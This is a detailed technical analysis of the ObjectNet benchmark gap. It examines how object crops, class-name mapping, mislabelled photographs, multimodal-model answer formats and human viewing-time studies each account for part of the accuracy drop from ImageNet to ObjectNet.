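In his tests with artificially distorted pictures, Borji resized both full photographs and boxes to 224×224 pixels. If he did the same in his main test, he squeezed the whole scene into a small square. An object a fifth as wide as the photograph would be about 45 pixels across, compared with about 102 in the BiT test. Squeezing alone lowered the ObjectNet accuracy of the much stronger EVA-CLIP-18B by 6 points. Some of the 20 to 30 points may therefore make up for losses that preparing the photographs differently would have avoided.

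Extra pretraining data helped BiT about as much on crops as on full photographs. BiT-L beat BiT-S by 22.2 points on crops and 22.7 on full photographs. If the extra data had mainly helped BiT pick out an object among others, cropping should have removed most of this lead. BiT-L must instead have become better at recognizing the objects themselves despite their rotation, the lighting or unfamiliar designs.

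### Crops and CLIP-type models

Nobody seems to have published the same test for CLIP or its successors. The nearest substitute is an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who enlarged ObjectNet's photographs by different amounts and cropped a fixed-size square from the centre. ImageNet-trained networks became more accurate as the enlargement increased, but a version of CLIP that takes 224×224 images was most accurate at the standard setting.

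Taesiri and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over many enlarged crops from all parts of the picture. CLIP's ObjectNet accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.1%, while changes for the five ImageNet-trained networks ranged from −2.4 to +3.0 points. They suggest that CLIP already focuses on the relevant part of a picture and needs some background to recognize the object there.

These squares are poor substitutes for object crops, however, because a square from the centre can cut a broom in half or miss an off-centre mug altogether. CLIP also had more correct answers to lose than the other networks. The experiment shows that indiscriminate enlargement hurts CLIP, but not what CLIP would score on images cropped to Borji's boxes.

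Tests on other pictures suggest that the result would depend on how tight the boxes are. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) uses a detection program to find the likely object and CLIP to classify the crop. Cropping exactly to the program's box was usually not the best choice, because the box could be too tight. In *Efficient Feature Distillation for Zero-shot Annotation Object Detection* (2023), CLIP classified objects cut from COCO scenes. More exact boxes improved its accuracy on large objects, but small objects needed more of their surroundings.

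### Why the gains cannot be added

Cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of the 2019 drop, and pretraining recovers 30 or 40. Both may fix the same mistakes, so adding the two gains could understate how much of the drop is left to explain.

Suppose an old network recognizes 30 of 100 photographs. With crops it recognizes 10 more, and a pretrained model recognizes 40 more than the old network from the full photographs. If the 10 gained by cropping are among those 40, cropping adds nothing for the pretrained model, and the total is 70. If none of the 10 are among the 40, and cropping also lets the pretrained model recognize them, the total is 80. The average scores for each change alone are the same in both cases, so one has to test the changes together to distinguish them.

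This has happened only for the BiT family. Adding the gains from cropping (5.6 points) and extra data (22.7 points) to BiT-S's score of 36.0% gives 64.3%. BiT-L scored 63.8% on crops, so the two gains hardly overlap for BiT.

This need not hold for stronger models. Perception Encoder recognizes 88.2% of the full photographs, so cropping cannot raise its accuracy by another 20 points. Cropping removed about 12% of BiT-L's errors, and removing the same share of Perception Encoder's errors would add only 1.5 points. Pretraining also changes how a model uses the background. When Kolesnikov and colleagues pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds, models trained only on ImageNet sometimes named absent objects that would have suited the background, while BiT-L tended to name the pasted object. Removing a misleading background helps a model less if the model already ignores it.

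### Counting any visible object as correct

Other objects in a picture can also lower a model's score without making it misrecognize anything. If a picture labelled "mug" also shows a laptop, the answer "laptop" is marked wrong even though a laptop is there. Cropping out the laptop prevents this. The alternative is to keep the full picture and accept the name of any object in it, which requires a complete list of the objects.

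Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, listed the objects in 10,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures. They gathered likely names from the top five guesses of ten models, asked crowd workers which names fitted, and then had other workers choose one name for each object and identify the main object. More than a fifth of the pictures showed objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Models' top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on these pictures. The difference almost vanished when the name of any object in the picture counted as correct.

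If the same penalty applied to ObjectNet, it could explain at most about 8 points of the 40-to-45-point drop. The penalty averages about 2 points on ImageNet, where it affects a fifth of the pictures, and would average 10 points on ObjectNet if every photograph showed several nameable objects.

The penalty could be larger on ObjectNet. In 650 of the 2,156 ImageNet pictures with several objects, most workers thought the label did not name the main object. Models still chose the recorded label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues think the models had learned patterns in ImageNet's labels, for example that a picture with both a spiked helmet and a military uniform is usually labeled as the helmet. These patterns don't help on ObjectNet, where the label is whatever object the worker agreed to photograph. The candidate list also matters,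 because a model that can choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names can name more of the surrounding objects than one limited to 113.

Top-5 accuracy gives a rough check on whether networks are often naming another object in the scene, because the correct name should then often be among their next four guesses. Yet the 2019 drop was about as large in top-5 as in top-1 accuracy. BiT-S, which also learned only from ImageNet, has a top-5 accuracy of 95.7% on ImageNet and 57.0% on ObjectNet. Cropping raises the ObjectNet figure to 64.4%, still 31 points below ImageNet. Borji objects that in a very crowded scene, all five guesses could name real objects without including the label. That objection is fair for full photographs, but few crops should contain five other nameable objects. Clutter and the choice of object therefore cannot account for most of the drop in networks like BiT-S.

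A direct test would require the names of all the objects in ObjectNet's photographs. Borji wrote in 2021 that no such annotations existed and proposed making them.

### The same test on ImageNetV2

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) made this calculation for ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test set with new pictures, in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They tested 315 ImageNet-trained models. By the usual score, the models were about 6 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap was between 0 and 11 points, and it was less than 1 point for 78 models. The team attributes the change to ImageNetV2 having more pictures with more than one valid label, about 48% compared with about 16% in ImageNet.

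Those two percentages come from different annotation projects, which weakens the comparison. Estimates for ImageNet alone range from 11% to about 33%, depending on the annotators and how thorough they were. An earlier study that sampled 1,000 pictures from each set found a far smaller difference, with 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels per picture, more answers would count as correct on that set, and this alone would shrink the accuracy gap. Anzaku and colleagues find that some difference remains between pictures with the same number of labels.

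The main lesson for ObjectNet is that scoring rules can lower accuracy by several points. ImageNetV2's drop was much smaller than ObjectNet's, and no one was asked to put objects in unusual positions for its images.

### When cropping lowers accuracy

Crops of ImageNet pictures have the opposite effect from crops of ObjectNet pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, present ReImageNet, a new set of labels for ImageNet's validation pictures, with boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight. The team cut out all 96,051 boxes, which cover a third of the picture on average, and tested eight models on them. These are five of them:

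| Model | Full picture (%) | Largest object (%) | At least one crop correct (%) | All crops (%) | Expanded crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 81.7 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 89.0 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 89.8 | 55.4 | 74.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5 | 79.5 | 90.7 | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 92.2 | 58.0 | 77.8 |

Showing a model only the largest object lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 11.0 points. Counting a picture as correct if the model recognized at least one of its crops raised accuracy by 0.2 to 6.3 points, but this gives the model several attempts at many pictures. Models scored higher on expanded crops, which include as much of the surroundings as possible without touching another object's box, than on tight crops. This comparison is only approximate because the team left out objects whose boxes overlapped.

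Missing context does not explain all of the loss. A model could name any of the valid objects in a full picture, while a crop normally has only one correct answer. The figures for all crops also include many small objects that a model could ignore in the full picture.

SigLIP 2 and Gemma 4, which learned from images and text, lost 16 to 18 points on the full set of crops, while the other three models lost 31 to 34. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels may depend heavily on ImageNet's usual framing, which would reconcile this result with the centre-crop experiment, in which enlarging ObjectNet's photographs hurt CLIP and helped ImageNet-trained networks. Cropping an ObjectNet photograph brings it closer to that framing, whereas cropping an ImageNet picture takes it further away. Models that learned from more varied pictures should depend less on the framing.

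Cropping is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when the object is small, other nameable objects surround it, and the model takes small images as input or was trained mainly on close-ups. It tends to lower accuracy when the object already fills much of the frame, when the crop is tight, or when the object is hard to identify without its surroundings.

Borji and the BiT team compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet pictures, which makes it hard to estimate how much framing contributed to the 2019 drop. Cropping both would probably narrow the gap further, but partly by making ImageNet harder. A better method is to give the objects the same share of the frame in both sets. Li and colleagues did this for 3,286 ImageNet-A pictures, cropping each so that the object filled about as much of the frame as is typical for its class in ImageNet, for example 12% for a volleyball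 and 68% for a red fox. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 36.3%. The same procedure would work on ObjectNet with Borji's bounding boxes.

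## Class names, label mapping and wrong labels

An answer is marked correct only if it matches the recorded label, so a model can recognize an object and still be marked wrong. ObjectNet and ImageNet divide household objects into different classes, some objects fit two names equally well, and some photographs have the wrong label. These problems probably explain only a few percentage points of the 2019 drop, but they could account for a third or more of the errors the best models still make.

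### From 1,000 outputs to 113 answers

An ImageNet classifier gives every picture 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. Testing it on the overlap classes requires a label mapping, which lists the ImageNet classes that count as correct for each ObjectNet class. The mapping is simple for bananas, but ImageNet has no general class for chairs, only narrower ones such as folding chair, rocking chair and barber chair, so a tester has to accept any of several ImageNet classes as correct.

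Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations*, published a mapping file and the program that uses it. The file has an entry for "Chair", for example. The program counts the classifier's first choice among all 1,000 names as correct if that name appears in the entry for the photographed object.

Another method is to pool the scores of all ImageNet classes that match a category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses this method for a set of pictures with nine categories. Each category gets the highest score among its matching classes, and the category with the highest score is the model's answer. One could also add up the scores of the matching classes.

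The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose a picture shows a cat on a chair, and a classifier gives Persian cat a probability of 0.30, table lamp 0.25, folding chair 0.20 and rocking chair 0.15. ObjectNet has desk lamps but no cats.

| Rule | Chair | Strongest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice among all 1,000 names | 0.20 | Persian cat, 0.30 | Wrong |
| Overlap classes only, highest score | 0.20 | Desk lamp, 0.25 | Wrong |
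| Overlap classes only, sum of scores | 0.35 | Desk lamp, 0.25 | Correct |

Pooling classes also makes the ImageNet side of the comparison easier, because a folding chair classified as a rocking chair now counts as correct there too.

Matching classes by name alone can produce badly wrong matches. For *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), researchers matched ImageNet classes to those in DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings. Their first attempt assigned pictures of hot dogs to the class "dog" and missed orangutans as a kind of monkey, because ImageNet's label for them doesn't contain "monkey". The researchers corrected such cases by hand, then checked which classes a model confused with each other on ordinary photographs. A bad match would appear as a class that the model seemed never to recognize.

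### Correct answers that count as wrong

Some ObjectNet classes may have low accuracy partly because of how they are mapped to ImageNet classes. In the 2019 test, ResNet-152 recognized fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. ImageNet has no class called French press, only related ones such as coffeepot and espresso maker, so a network that roughly identifies the object may still output a label that the mapping doesn't accept.

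Pitchers have a different problem. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) list pairs of ImageNet classes that people can hardly tell apart in pictures, including pitcher and water jug, and printer and photocopier. They accept either name for both classes in a pair. A mapping that links ObjectNet's pitchers only to ImageNet's pitchers would count "water jug" as an error.

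Some ImageNet classes are narrower than the ObjectNet classes they are matched to. ImageNet's only bench class is "park bench", whereas ObjectNet's photographs were taken in people's homes. In an early run of Borji's program, AlexNet's top guess was wrong for all 132 bench images, even when they were cropped to the object, and its top five guesses included the right label for only 4. AlexNet is a weak network and did badly on most classes, so the mismatch may explain only part of this result.

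Other confusions arise within ObjectNet's own list. While drawing his boxes, Borji noted six groups of classes that are easy to mix up:

- bath towel, full-sized towel, bed sheet, and dishrag or hand towel
- sandal, men's dress shoe and running shoe
- T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt
- ruler, spatula, pen and match
- padlock and combination lock
- envelope and letter

Some of these are visual mistakes, such as taking a match for a pen in a blurred picture. But a combination padlock belongs to both lock classes, and a photograph doesn't show whether someone uses a towel for hands or dishes. ImageNet has no classes for letters or bed sheets, so those two classes matter only in tests on all 313 classes. They may be one reason even the best models lose 9 or 10 points there.

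Most confusions of this kind do not count as errors in top-5 accuracy. As Borji points out, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and a classifier can get any turtle right by listing all five. A network that scores "padlock" and "combination lock" about equally will usually have both among its five guesses. The 2019 drop was about as large in top-5 as in top-1 accuracy, so near-synonyms cannot have caused much of it. Five guesses help little when a class has no good ImageNet counterpart, because the accepted name does not fit the object.

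### CLIP with ObjectNet's own class names

A zero-shot model can avoid some of these problems because the tester can give it any class names. CLIP's developers tested this by running the same model twice, once with ImageNet's class names, pooling the answers where necessary, and once with ObjectNet's own class names. Using ObjectNet's names raised accuracy by 2.3 points, to the reported 72.3%.

The developers found the gain curious, since ObjectNet's makers had chosen many classes to match ImageNet's. A likely reason is that "a photo of a bench" describes a bench in a hallway better than "a photo of a park bench" does. The average gain across seven test sets was larger, at 5 points, but most of it came from a few sets whose classes matched ImageNet's poorly. One of them, a set of video frames, has a class for people. ImageNet doesn't, so testers had combined ImageNet's classes for baseball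 players, bridegrooms and scuba divers.

The 2.3 points are a net gain of about 430 correctly classified photographs. They measure how much better wording helps one model, not all the accuracy lost to the mapping, because ObjectNet's names do not remove overlaps such as the one between padlocks and combination locks. The networks of 2019 could not have gained in the same way, because their last layer has 1,000 fixed outputs, and renaming the "park bench" output to "bench" would not change which pictures it responds to.

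### How many labels are wrong

ObjectNet has some wrong labels as well as ambiguous names. Borji gives three examples, labeled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray, but does not estimate how common such errors are. He also shows objects that people can recognize only by reading the text on them, such as a pet food container. Those labels are correct, and newer models can often use the text. Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 scored 96% on ImageNet pictures that require reading, about 6 points above its average for pictures with one valid label. EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, scored about 7 points below its own average.

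Taori and colleagues assumed that people had reviewed the test sets thoroughly enough that all the labels were correct, and mentioned Borji's doubts in a footnote. Their measure of effective robustness therefore counts a model's disagreement with a wrong label as an error by the model.

In 2026 Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels without looking at ObjectNet's photographs one by one. They used two models, the largest SigLIP 2 and GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, which takes pictures as well as text and answers in words. The method has five steps:

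1. Run both models on ImageNet's validation pictures of the classes that ObjectNet also has, and keep the pictures for which they give the same answer.
2. Compare these shared answers with ReImageNet, the team's corrected labels. The shared answer was wrong for 5.30% of the pictures.
3. Run both models on ObjectNet's 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. They gave the same answer for 11,916, or 64%.
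4. Compare these answers with ObjectNet's labels. They contradicted the label for 8.96%, or 1,068 photographs.
5. Assume that the models make the same mistake together as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and attribute the rest to wrong labels.

The last step gives

(0.0896 − 0.0530) × 11,916 = 436

wrong labels, or 2.3% of the 18,574 photographs. (This has nothing to do with CLIP's gain of 2.3 points from better names.) Volkov and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. The method cannot find wrong labels among the 6,658 photographs on which the models disagree, so the true number could well be higher.

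### Whether 436 is really a minimum

The estimate depends on the assumption in the fifth step. ObjectNet's unusual positions could mislead both models in the same way. For example, both might classify a plate seen exactly from the side as a tray, and the method would then count the photograph as mislabelled.

The next table shows how the estimate changes with the rate of shared mistakes on ObjectNet.

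| Shared mistakes (% of the 11,916 photographs) | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 2.65 | 752 |
| 5.30 (the rate on ImageNet) | 436 |
| 6.30 | 317 |
| 7.30 | 198 |
| 8.96 | 0 |

Each additional percentage point of shared mistakes lowers the estimated number of wrong labels by 119. The estimate would fall to zero if the models made shared mistakes 1.7 times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet.

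Volkov and colleagues chose these two models because they expected the models' errors to be unrelated. The evidence comes from Kisel and colleagues, who found that multimodal language models and other classifiers tend to fail on different ImageNet pictures. But Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o rather than GPT-5.4 and did not use ObjectNet.

The two models' errors are not independent on ImageNet either. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 is wrong on about 22% of the pictures and SigLIP 2 on 11%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.5% of the pictures (0.22 × 0.11), and they would seldom choose the same wrong name. Over all classes, when the two models give the same answer, it is wrong 4.74% of the time. Even if they agree on only two thirds of the pictures, they give the same wrong answer on about 3% of all pictures.

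One reason may be how the team processed GPT-5.4's answers. The model described each picture freely, and a text encoder then matched the description to the closest class name. SigLIP 2's text encoder had worked best for GPT-4o. If the team also used it for GPT-5.4, the same encoder processed both models' answers and could have confused the same two class names for both.

SigLIP 2's error rates offer a rough check on whether ObjectNet is harder than ImageNet for these models. SigLIP 2 misclassifies 12% of ObjectNet's photographs of the overlap classes and 11% of ImageNet's pictures under the ReImageNet labels. If shared mistakes rose in the same proportion, the estimate would be about 380 wrong labels. But SigLIP 2's error rate on the other cleaned version of ImageNet is only 7.1%, and using that figure would bring the estimate down to zero. The check is inconclusive because both calculations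 compare error rates on different classes, and the 12% already includes any wrong labels in ObjectNet.

Photographs that show several objects also inflate the estimate. On ImageNet, a shared answer counted as correct if it named any listed object. ObjectNet has only one label per photograph, so the method treats a correct label as suspect if both models name another object in the scene.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some of the 5.30% on ImageNet may be mistakes in the new labels, which the team is still checking. In an earlier round of that work, Kisel and colleagues took difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with their corrected labels and showed annotators its answers. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. If half of the apparent shared mistakes on ImageNet were really label errors, ObjectNet would have about 750 wrong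 labels, as in the first row of the table.

The results for other test sets suggest that difficult pictures can be mistaken for mislabelled ones. On ImageNet-A, the two models' shared answers contradicted 14.8% of the labels, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a network got wrong, which include mislabelled pictures but also ones that mislead models. The corresponding increase for ObjectNet, from 5.3% to 9.0%, is among the smallest of the six sets in the study, which fits with its makers having checked every photograph by hand.

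The figure of 436 is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a minimum. People could settle the question by checking the 1,068 photographs on which both models' answers differ from the label, and could also count how many show a second object that fits the models' answer.

Wrong labels lower scores on ImageNet too. Volkov and colleagues consider about 12% of its original labels incorrect. On pictures with at least one valid object, their new labels raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by 2.3 points, about as much as correcting 436 labels could add on ObjectNet. Correcting both datasets would leave the gap between the model's ImageNet and ObjectNet scores roughly unchanged.

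### Answer formats for multimodal language models

The class names matter even more for models that answer in words. Kisel and colleagues gave several multimodal language models the same 625 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, and varied the list of names the models had to choose from. Three of the lists had four names and the last had all 1,000. With four names, the models saw one picture at a time and answered with a letter. With all 1,000, they had to write out the name. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL also received ten pictures at once with the full list, but in a separate test, batches of ten hardly changed their accuracy. The next table gives accuracy in percent, measured against ImageNet's original labels.

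| Names offered | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name and 3 random ones | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Correct name and 3 with similar wording or meaning | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| Correct name and 3 that a strong classifier often confuses with it | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| All 1,000 names | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 |

GPT-4o's score ranges over 25 points. All four models score almost perfectly, and about equally, when the alternatives are random, but GPT-4o scores 32 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision when they must choose among all the class names.

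The team also let the models answer freely and matched each answer to the closest class name, as Volkov and colleagues later did with GPT-5.4. On 31,250 pictures, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.4% with the full list to 70.9%, but raised LLaVA-OneVision's from 43.4% to 62.0%. With the full list, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 had almost the same accuracy, but with free answers Qwen3-VL was more than 9 points ahead.

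Part of the reason is that models sometimes give names that are not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of the pictures, Qwen3-VL for 11% and GPT-4o for 5%. If the tester counts all of these as errors, the score partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Matching these names to the closest ones on the list added 9.3 points to LLaVA-OneVision's score and 1.0 to GPT-4o's. Asking for a class number instead of a name reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the 625 pictures from 42.6% to 7.7%.

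How the pictures are grouped also affects accuracy. When the team sent ten pictures of the same class together, the models often gave them all the same name, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.0%, up from 75.8% with mixed pictures. Borji's program reads ObjectNet's photographs from a separate folder for each class, so a tester who sent them to a multimodal model folder by folder, several at a time, could inflate the scores without noticing.

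These results are from ImageNet, and the effects on ObjectNet could be larger or smaller. They still show that a score of 95% or 99% on ObjectNet would mean little if the model chose from only four names. A comparison with Perception Encoder or SigLIP 2 requires the same 113 names, pictures shown one at a time or in random order, and a stated rule for answers not on the list. Measuring the ObjectNet gap also requires testing ImageNet in the same format, since a change of format can easily move a score by more than the few points that now separate scores on the two datasets.

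### How many points each effect could explain

Only CLIP's gain from better class names comes from a direct test on ObjectNet. The other figures are rough calculations for ResNet-152 in 2019, at 29% accuracy, and for a zero-shot model at about 88%.

Suppose ten of the 113 classes map so poorly to ImageNet's classes that ResNet-152 gets none of their photographs right, when it would otherwise reach its average accuracy of 29% on them. The poor mapping would then lower its overall accuracy by 10/113 × 29, or 2.6 points. A new model tested with ObjectNet's class names would avoid most of this loss, while one tested with ImageNet's names might lose about 2 points, as CLIP did.

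Borji's groups of confusable classes contain 20 names. If all of them were overlap classes, and a model were marked wrong on a tenth of their photographs for giving an equally good name, its overall accuracy would be 1.8 points lower (20/113 × 10).

A wrong label lowers a model's score only if the model recognizes the object. With 2.3% of labels wrong, ResNet-152 would lose 0.7 points (0.29 × 2.3) and the new model about 2. With 750 wrong labels, they would lose about 1 and 4 points, respectively.

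For old networks, the most uncertain factor is the length of the candidate list, which probably accounts for no more than the 10 points that ResNet-152 gained when Barbu and colleagues retrained its last layer on eight pictures per class.

| Effect | ResNet-152 (points of ObjectNet accuracy) | Zero-shot model at 88% (points of ObjectNet accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Class names and mapping | 0–3 | 0–2 |
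| Confusable classes | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Wrong labels | 0–1 | 0–4 |
| 1,000 names instead of 113 | 0–10 | 0 (already 113) |
| Answer format | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because neither kind of model answers in words. For multimodal language models, the answer format could matter more than all the other effects combined.

The ranges overlap, since a photograph of a combination padlock may count under both mapping and confusable classes. Most of the effects also lower ImageNet scores, so they contribute less to the 2019 drop of 40 to 45 points than the table's figures imply. For Perception Encoder, the midpoints of the ranges add up to about 4 of the 12 points it still misses. The 436 suspected wrong labels would make up a fifth of its 2,192 errors, but about 3% of ResNet-152's more than 13,000.

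## Remaining errors compared with human recognition

The best models still misclassify about 12% of ObjectNet's photographs in the overlap classes. People would miss some of these objects too, because the photograph is dark or blurred or shows the object from an angle that hides its shape. But with a few seconds to look, people recognize the objects in nearly all the clearer photographs, including many that CLIP gets wrong. Unusual poses probably cause some of the remaining errors, since they mislead most models in tests that vary only the pose, but how many they cause on ObjectNet is unknown.

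### The 95% figure

The preliminary figure of about 95% for human accuracy on ObjectNet comes from one sentence in the 2019 paper. Barbu and colleagues do not say how many photographs the seven annotators saw or how they matched the annotators' answers to the labels.

The annotators named the objects present in a scene, while a model gets one answer. This makes the annotators' task easier in one way, because someone who lists "mug, laptop, table" can be right if the label is any of the three. It can also be harder, because a model chooses from a list of names, while an annotator without one might write "cup" for a mug and be marked wrong. Borji also objects that naming the objects in a scene differs from recognizing an isolated object without its surroundings.

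Barbu and colleagues give two main reasons why annotators consistently mislabelled some photographs. Either the object was an unusual example of its class, or the viewpoint was degenerate, meaning it hid the object's shape, as an exactly edge-on view of a baking sheet would.

Borji collected 70 photographs from the overlap classes that he considers hard for people. Seven show printers, six show remote controls and five show desk lamps. Some are hard because of the conditions: a fan is moving, a hammer lies in shadow, a printer stands in dim light, and hands partly hide a sock and a shovel. Others show unusual examples of an object, including a helmet and an orange. He calls a tennis racket and a tray extremely difficult without giving a cause. Borji picked the photographs by eye and does not report testing people on them, and at least three are mislabeled. The collection shows that people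 cannot recognize the objects in some photographs, but not how many such photographs there are. In his 2021 paper, Borji writes that a large number of photographs are hard for people, but he describes that analysis as somewhat anecdotal.

### Human accuracy by viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people must see a picture before they can name the object. The team, which includes several of ObjectNet's makers, chose 50 household classes that are easy to tell apart and took 2,500 pictures of them from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet. Each trial had three steps:

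1. A square crop around the object appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
2. A scrambled pattern replaced it for half a second, to interrupt any further processing of the picture.
3. The person chose one of the 50 class names, with no time limit.

The 2,647 participants worked online, and seven of them saw each picture at each duration. The team removed 229 pictures for reasons such as wrong labels, bad crops or the same worker seeing a picture twice, which left 4,771 pictures and 200,382 answers. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the participants recognized the object. With only seven answers per duration, a single answer can change a picture's minimum viewing time.

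Twelve people also took the test in a laboratory with 200 of the pictures. After 10 seconds of viewing, they were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 percentage points better than the online workers, who were probably more distracted.

People found ObjectNet's pictures about as hard to recognise as ImageNet's. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) had reported the same in *Growing ObjectNet*, from an earlier stage of the experiment. However, the team used all 50 ImageNet validation pictures of each class, but only those ObjectNet pictures in which the cropped object was centred and clear. This probably left out some of ObjectNet's hardest pictures, and cropping removed the clutter from the rest.

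Together, the two human results suggest a ceiling of roughly 95% for ObjectNet's full photographs, with several points of uncertainty. The laboratory result is too high because it applies to clear, checked pictures. Even after choosing clear ones, the team discarded 85 of the 2,500 ObjectNet pictures (3.4%), though some of these may have been fine. Wrong labels alone could lower a perfect observer's score by 2 to 4 points. The online workers' accuracy of about 90% is probably too low because it includes lapses of attention. If the true figure is between 90% and 97%, the best model's 88.2% is 2 to 9 points below it.

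Models could exceed human accuracy, because a model may recognize more kinds of padlock or printer than most people do. Wrong labels limit accuracy more strictly, because a model can match them only by making the same mistake.

### Model accuracy on easy and hard pictures

Mayo and colleagues ran dozens of models on the same crops with the same 50 classes. Their results include something that the published benchmark scores lack, which is ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy on matching classes. ResNet-152 scored 90.3% on the ImageNet pictures and 64.5% on the ObjectNet pictures, a gap of 25.8 points. The largest CLIP model scored 92.0% and 86.9%, a gap of 5.1 points. By this comparison CLIP recovered

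(25.8 − 5.1) / 25.8 = 80%

of the older network's gap. The starting gap is much smaller than the 40 to 45 points of 2019, because the crops, the choice of clear pictures and the short list of distinct classes had already made ObjectNet easier.

The next table compares small and large models of four kinds. The easiest pictures are those that most people recognized after a 17-millisecond view, and the hardest are those that most people needed the 10-second view to recognize. SWSL models learned from pictures outside ImageNet as well as those in it, and a vision transformer is a network that processes a picture as a set of patches.

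| Model | ObjectNet, easiest (%) | ObjectNet, hardest (%) | ObjectNet gap, easiest (points) | ObjectNet gap, hardest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.5 | 30.7 | 8.3 | 42.0 |
| Vision transformer, small | 43.6 | 10.7 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| Vision transformer, large | 96.6 | 44.9 | 2.2 | 35.8 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 94.0 | 47.2 | 2.2 | 30.7 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 94.0 | 57.4 | 2.9 | 28.1 |
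| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 88.9 | 33.6 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | 97.4 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Mayo and colleagues conclude that most families of models improve on easy pictures as they grow but hardly improve on hard ones, with CLIP as the exception. This holds for the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy, but the larger ResNets and vision transformers do recognize more of the hard ObjectNet pictures. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-18 by about 10 points on both the easiest and the hardest ObjectNet pictures. Its gap on the hardest pictures is wider because it gains 24 points on the hardest ImageNet pictures. The larger vision transformer also recognizes many more hard ObjectNet pictures than the small one, but it gains even more on hard ImageNet pictures.

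CLIP gained 8.5 points on the easiest ObjectNet pictures and 36.5 on the hardest. Its gap may be smaller partly because the team fine-tuned every other model on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes. A linear probe on CLIP showed that training on ImageNet's labels widens the gap. The team also used ImageNet's validation set, the source of the test pictures, in this fine-tuning. If the networks trained on the test pictures, their ImageNet scores are too high, although scores of around 90% suggest that they did not memorize them.

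Neither problem can explain the difference on the hardest ObjectNet pictures, where CLIP recognized 70.1% and ResNet-152 only 30.7%. The two models were almost equally accurate on the hardest ImageNet pictures, at 72.3% and 72.7%.

The large CLIP model still missed 30% of the hardest ObjectNet pictures. More than half of the online workers recognized each of these after 10 seconds, and people in the laboratory had almost no trouble even with the hardest pictures, so unrecognizable photographs do not explain these errors. Mayo and colleagues did not test SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, so it is unknown how the newest models' errors divide between easy and hard pictures.

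Pictures that people need to view for longer to recognize tend to show atypical specimens, difficult lighting, partly hidden objects, or blur. The team found no more exact explanation in an existing set of labels that describe how ImageNet pictures differ from typical ones. Annotators had marked the pose as unusual in 21% of the easiest ImageNet pictures and 23% of the hardest, so pose explains little about which ImageNet pictures people find hard. However, ImageNet contains few poses as odd as ObjectNet's.

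### The missing breakdown by control

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of ObjectNet accuracy by rotation, viewpoint or background for CLIP or any newer model. The only one available is from 2019, for ResNet-152. An overall score of 88% cannot show which of these controls still cause errors. A model could score 88% by recognizing 88% of the objects in every rotation, or 98% in half of the rotations and 78% in the other half.

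The nearest substitute is *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), which compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 fine-tuned ones with 127 ImageNet models. It breaks accuracy down by ten visual factors, including pose, lighting and background, but uses ImageNet's validation images. Photographers chose the poses and backgrounds in those images, so the results cannot replace a test that assigns them at random.

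The missing analysis would take little work, because every ObjectNet photograph comes with its assigned rotation, viewpoint and room. It would also be fairly precise if the tester pooled the classes instead of ranking the settings within each class. At 88% accuracy, the standard error would be half a percentage point for each room, with about 4,640 photographs, and 1.7 points for each of the 50 rotations, with about 370. Pooling would miss effects that differ between objects. To detect those, a tester could decide in advance which rooms are usual for each object and compare accuracy in those rooms with accuracy in the others.

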